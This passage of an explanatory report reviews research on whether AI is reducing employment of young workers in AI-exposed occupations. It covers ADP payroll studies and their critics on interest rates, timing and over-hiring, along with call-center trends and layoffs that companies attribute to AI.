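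### Young workers on US payrolls

The best-known evidence that AI affects beginners comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

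Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

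The 19% reflects slower hiring, not a fifth of young workers in these occupations losing their jobs. After 2022, hiring of young workers fell further in these occupations than in the least exposed ones, while the rate at which young workers left or lost jobs fell at least as much. Employers in the wider job market are also hiring and dismissing fewer people than in 2022. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise reported in November that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

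The declines are concentrated in certain occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, showed large job losses in July 2026 among the youngest software developers and customer service representatives, while employment in both occupations grew among older workers. Stock clerks, who are much less exposed to AI, showed little difference by age. Home health aides are also less exposed, and the youngest had the largest gains.

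### Why the average hardly moves

Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with the result for young people, because they are a small part of the workforce.

Take 10,000 workers with the same make-up as the sample in November 2022. According to the dashboard, 7.4% of them, or 740, were aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put about 57% of that age group in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Applying their growth rates gives the following:

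| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25 in the more exposed occupations | 422 | 375 |
| Aged 22–25 in other occupations | 318 | 350 |
| All other ages | 9,260 | 9,875 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,600 |

If the first group had grown as fast as the second, it would have reached 464 jobs, 89 more than it did. With those jobs and no change elsewhere, total employment would have grown by 6.9% instead of 6%. An economist who looked only at the total would have had no reason to suspect a shortfall, since employment growth over three and a half years varies by more than 0.9 percentage points for many reasons.

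This can happen without any of the 422 losing a job. People turn 26, find other work or get promoted, and the group shrinks if employers replace fewer of them. The faster work described in the last section is enough to cause this, because a manager whose experienced staff get more done with AI can leave a junior vacancy unfilled.

### Other evidence on beginners

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger looked at seniority instead of age. They used US résumés and job postings to compare companies that had adopted generative AI with companies that hadn't, and found that fewer people were entering junior roles at the adopters. The adopters may differ from other companies in ways that also affect hiring. For example, they may already have been planning to reorganize.

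Magnus Lodefalk and co-authors found in Swedish national registers that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5%, mostly through reduced hiring. This is much less than the American 19%, though the two figures don't use the same comparison. The Swedish evidence is still useful because registers don't depend on which companies are customers of a payroll firm.

US government records are partly consistent with this. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Lee Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell in AI-exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have started earlier in adjusted data. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by major. Among those from the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage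 points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The fall in earnings seems to conflict with the ADP data, in which base pay followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed occupations. But the ADP comparison covers people who got into an exposed occupation, while the Census figure includes graduates who ended up somewhere else. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of accounting graduates without changing what accountants earn. (ADP's figures also leave out bonuses and shares, so they could miss some changes in pay.)

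The strongest contrary evidence on graduates is from the summer of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey for June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work. By then, AI use had become common enough that an effect might be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

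This makes a general crisis for graduates unlikely, at least by August. Graduates from the most exposed majors may still have done worse, since Fairlie and Wu's main results average over everyone with a recent degree, from nurses to programmers. An accounting graduate who works in a shop also counts as employed.

### Whether the decline began too early

Six months before ATLAS came out, two of its authors, Iscenko and Curto Millet, argued in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explained young workers' trouble with entry-level jobs better than AI did. They used 238 million US job ads from September 2019 to August 2025. Ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply.

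They also doubted that AI could have caused the decline so quickly. In the first version of the payroll study, almost half of the total drop in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to be the cause, companies across the country would have had to decide within about six months that an unreliable new chatbot could do junior work, and then rebuild their procedures around it. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security guarantees for companies, only came out in August 2023.

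Iscenko and Curto Millet explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 25-year-olds leave the youngest group and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinks by 25%, while every older group stays the same size. Total employment falls by only about 2%, as the 65-year-olds retire. An economist who saw only the age groups might conclude that something had made young workers unnecessary, even though employers had treated all ages alike.

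Their data on job ads support this reading, since postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown hurts newcomers most, but reply that hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell below the level needed to keep the group at its normal size, which didn't happen to other workers. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. People can start those jobs before they are 22, so the number of young workers in them depends less on each year's graduates.

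Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each of 22 broad job groups were to be claiming benefits. In the groups most exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. If AI were the cause, one would expect the rise to speed up after the release.

The dispute centers on new graduates rather than laid-off workers, and new graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward went into jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. Students whose courses had covered more material that language models can handle found work faster after ChatGPT came out.

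In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects a whole firm equally. In this comparison, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024, and the researchers concede that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. SIEPR considers 2024 a much more plausible start for an AI effect, because companies were by then using more and better models.

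The estimates within firms have the most believable timing, but they have since become less secure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that after they improved how they match jobs to exposure scores, these estimates were still negative but depended more on the details of the method. Their August 2026 paper leads with the simpler comparison, which is more stable but doesn't account for what was happening at each firm.

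The critics' evidence is limited because it ends early. The job ads stop in August 2025, the unemployment claims in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job starts in December 2024. A decline that began in 2022 must have had some cause other than ChatGPT, but AI could have taken over as a cause later. Frank and colleagues themselves argue that no single date separates the periods before and after AI, because the models improved continuously.

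### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the same month ads for exposed jobs started to fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Frank and colleagues found that once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed jobs differently, adding the period after ChatGPT's release to the analysis explained almost nothing more.

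Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea using another team's estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, and found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction work, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. The gap among young workers also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. But the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not apply well to an office worker at a software company in 2022.

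Another possible explanation is over-hiring. Companies took on many people for office and technology jobs during the pandemic, and some of the later decline could be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this at firms with records back to 2018. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, which over-hiring alone can't explain. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms changes the result very little.

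The table shows how adjusting for other differences between occupations affects the results for the same firms. It gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
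| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half. After adjusting for all three factors, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the smaller figures, which allow for education, are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the figures with and without education as the two ends of a range. In occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in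 the least exposed ones, which supports the higher end of the range.

Remote work is a weaker alternative explanation in these data, though not in all data. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job ads and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring. The idea is that beginners learn less when their colleagues work from home, so employers have less reason to hire them. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is possible.

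### Who is in the payroll data

The decline whose causes are in dispute may be smaller in the country as a whole than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a government survey much larger than the monthly one. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and 2.2 points in the survey, where the margin of error included zero.

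The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American firm, and each had to stay in the records for the whole period, so young people who went to work for a new company disappear from the data. The results are similar without that requirement, but ADP's clients in general still tend to be larger than average. The difference between ADP's records and the survey is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and recent changes to how the survey weights its answers explain part of it.

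The national figures can't settle the question, because most surveys include too few young people in any one kind of job. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the Current Population Survey's small sample limits what it can show for narrow age groups. The larger survey available to Brynjolfsson and colleagues ended in 2024, before much of the decline. The large national effect is still unproven, and the Swedish figure suggests that the effect may be smaller in other countries.

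### How researchers measure exposure

Most of these studies use ratings of what AI could do to identify the jobs it affects. The most common ratings come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could save a lot of time on each O*NET task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings. In the version Frank and colleagues use, computer and mathematical jobs score 0.74 and construction jobs score 0.07.

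The Yale researchers found little relationship between exposure and actual use of Claude. If exposed occupations share another problem, such as dependence on college graduates or remote work, the scores will reflect that too.

The "most exposed" group is also broader than its name suggests. Brynjolfsson's team put the same number of occupations in each of its five groups, but exposed occupations tend to have more workers in the ADP sample. On the dashboard, the most exposed fifth of occupations contains 38% of all workers, and the least exposed fifth contains 6%. Few workers in the most exposed group are likely to have jobs in which AI could do most of the work.

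The main result does not depend heavily on the choice of score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, and employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% with each.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a more informative test with Anthropic's data on whether people using Claude for each occupation's tasks mostly automate the work or collaborate on it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference between occupations) in the share of automated use. The share of collaborative use had no clear link to their employment. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more collaborative use.

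This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. But the conversations don't show who was using Claude, and an occupation with many standardized tasks might be easy to automate and also easy to cut back for other reasons.

### Call centers

If AI replaces workers, one would expect to see it first in customer service, because companies can have chatbots answer callers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

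The Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, seems to be an exception. According to the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026), the country's industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

The two reports can both be right. The Philippine figure includes business process firms, which do bookkeeping and other office work for foreign clients as well as answering calls. Companies in rich countries may also be moving calls to the Philippines while chatbots reduce the total number that people answer. The association has an interest in describing a healthy industry, and Revelio relies heavily on online profiles, which may not represent call center workers equally well everywhere.

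The global drop of 5.3% in nearly three years was in the total, not just among beginners, in an industry that had grown for over a decade. Of the results here, it is the closest to what people usually mean by AI replacing workers, though it is not a collapse and the timing alone doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies' statements suggest far more replacement than the payroll data do. SIEPR cites a June 2026 report that AI had become the reason employers gave most often for job cuts. A large wave of dismissals caused by AI would probably raise the rate at which people in exposed occupations leave their jobs, but in the ADP data through June that rate had fallen. In California, however, another team found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers.

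A company that says it cut jobs "because of AI" can also mean several things. It may have software that now does the work. It may be cutting staff to pay for data centers and AI subscriptions, in which case people lose their jobs even though AI does none of their work. Or it may be "AI-washing", which means blaming AI for cuts it needed anyway because it hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR finds signs of all three and notes that even some AI industry leaders, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, doubt companies' claims that AI is behind their job cuts.

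A company's claim that AI replaced workers is easier to believe if the company can name the tasks AI took over and doesn't soon hire for the same job again, at home or abroad. Few announcements contain enough detail to check this.

Layoff announcements may exaggerate AI's role in job cuts and leave out its more common effect on hiring and the combining of roles. Human resources executives told SHRM, their professional association, that AI's influence was more evident in combining roles and avoiding new hires than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. A company that decides not to advertise jobs doesn't have to explain the decision, as it would with layoffs.

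### Which results would conflict with ATLAS

These findings could make Google's interpretation of what people ask Gemini to do less believable, but they can't contradict the count itself. If employment had fallen sharply at all ages in the exposed occupations, it would be hard to maintain that people mainly use AI for help with tasks they go on doing themselves, but nobody has found such a fall. The stable totals from Yale, Denmark and SIEPR fit Google's interpretation well, as does the growth in jobs for experienced workers where people use AI collaboratively.

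The decline among young workers is also compatible with ATLAS, because AI could have reduced their employment even while most conversations with Gemini were collaborative. If it did, the headline that AI isn't replacing workers would be wrong. Iscenko and Curto Millet think AI mostly hasn't caused the decline so far, although they add that advanced tools could still reduce demand for beginners.

Young software developers are the hardest case to reconcile with Google's results. Much of programming is non-routine cognitive work, and Google found that people rarely asked Gemini to do the whole of such a task. If AI has reduced hiring of these developers, either help with parts of the job is enough for employers to need fewer beginners, or people hand over whole tasks in the coding tools that ATLAS leaves out. The same two explanations could apply to customer service, where a company's chatbot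 would usually run on paid API access, whose content Google didn't have.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare automation with employment only because Anthropic publishes its figures by task. If Google did the same, economists could check whether hiring of young people has also fallen most in the occupations where users hand whole tasks to Gemini.
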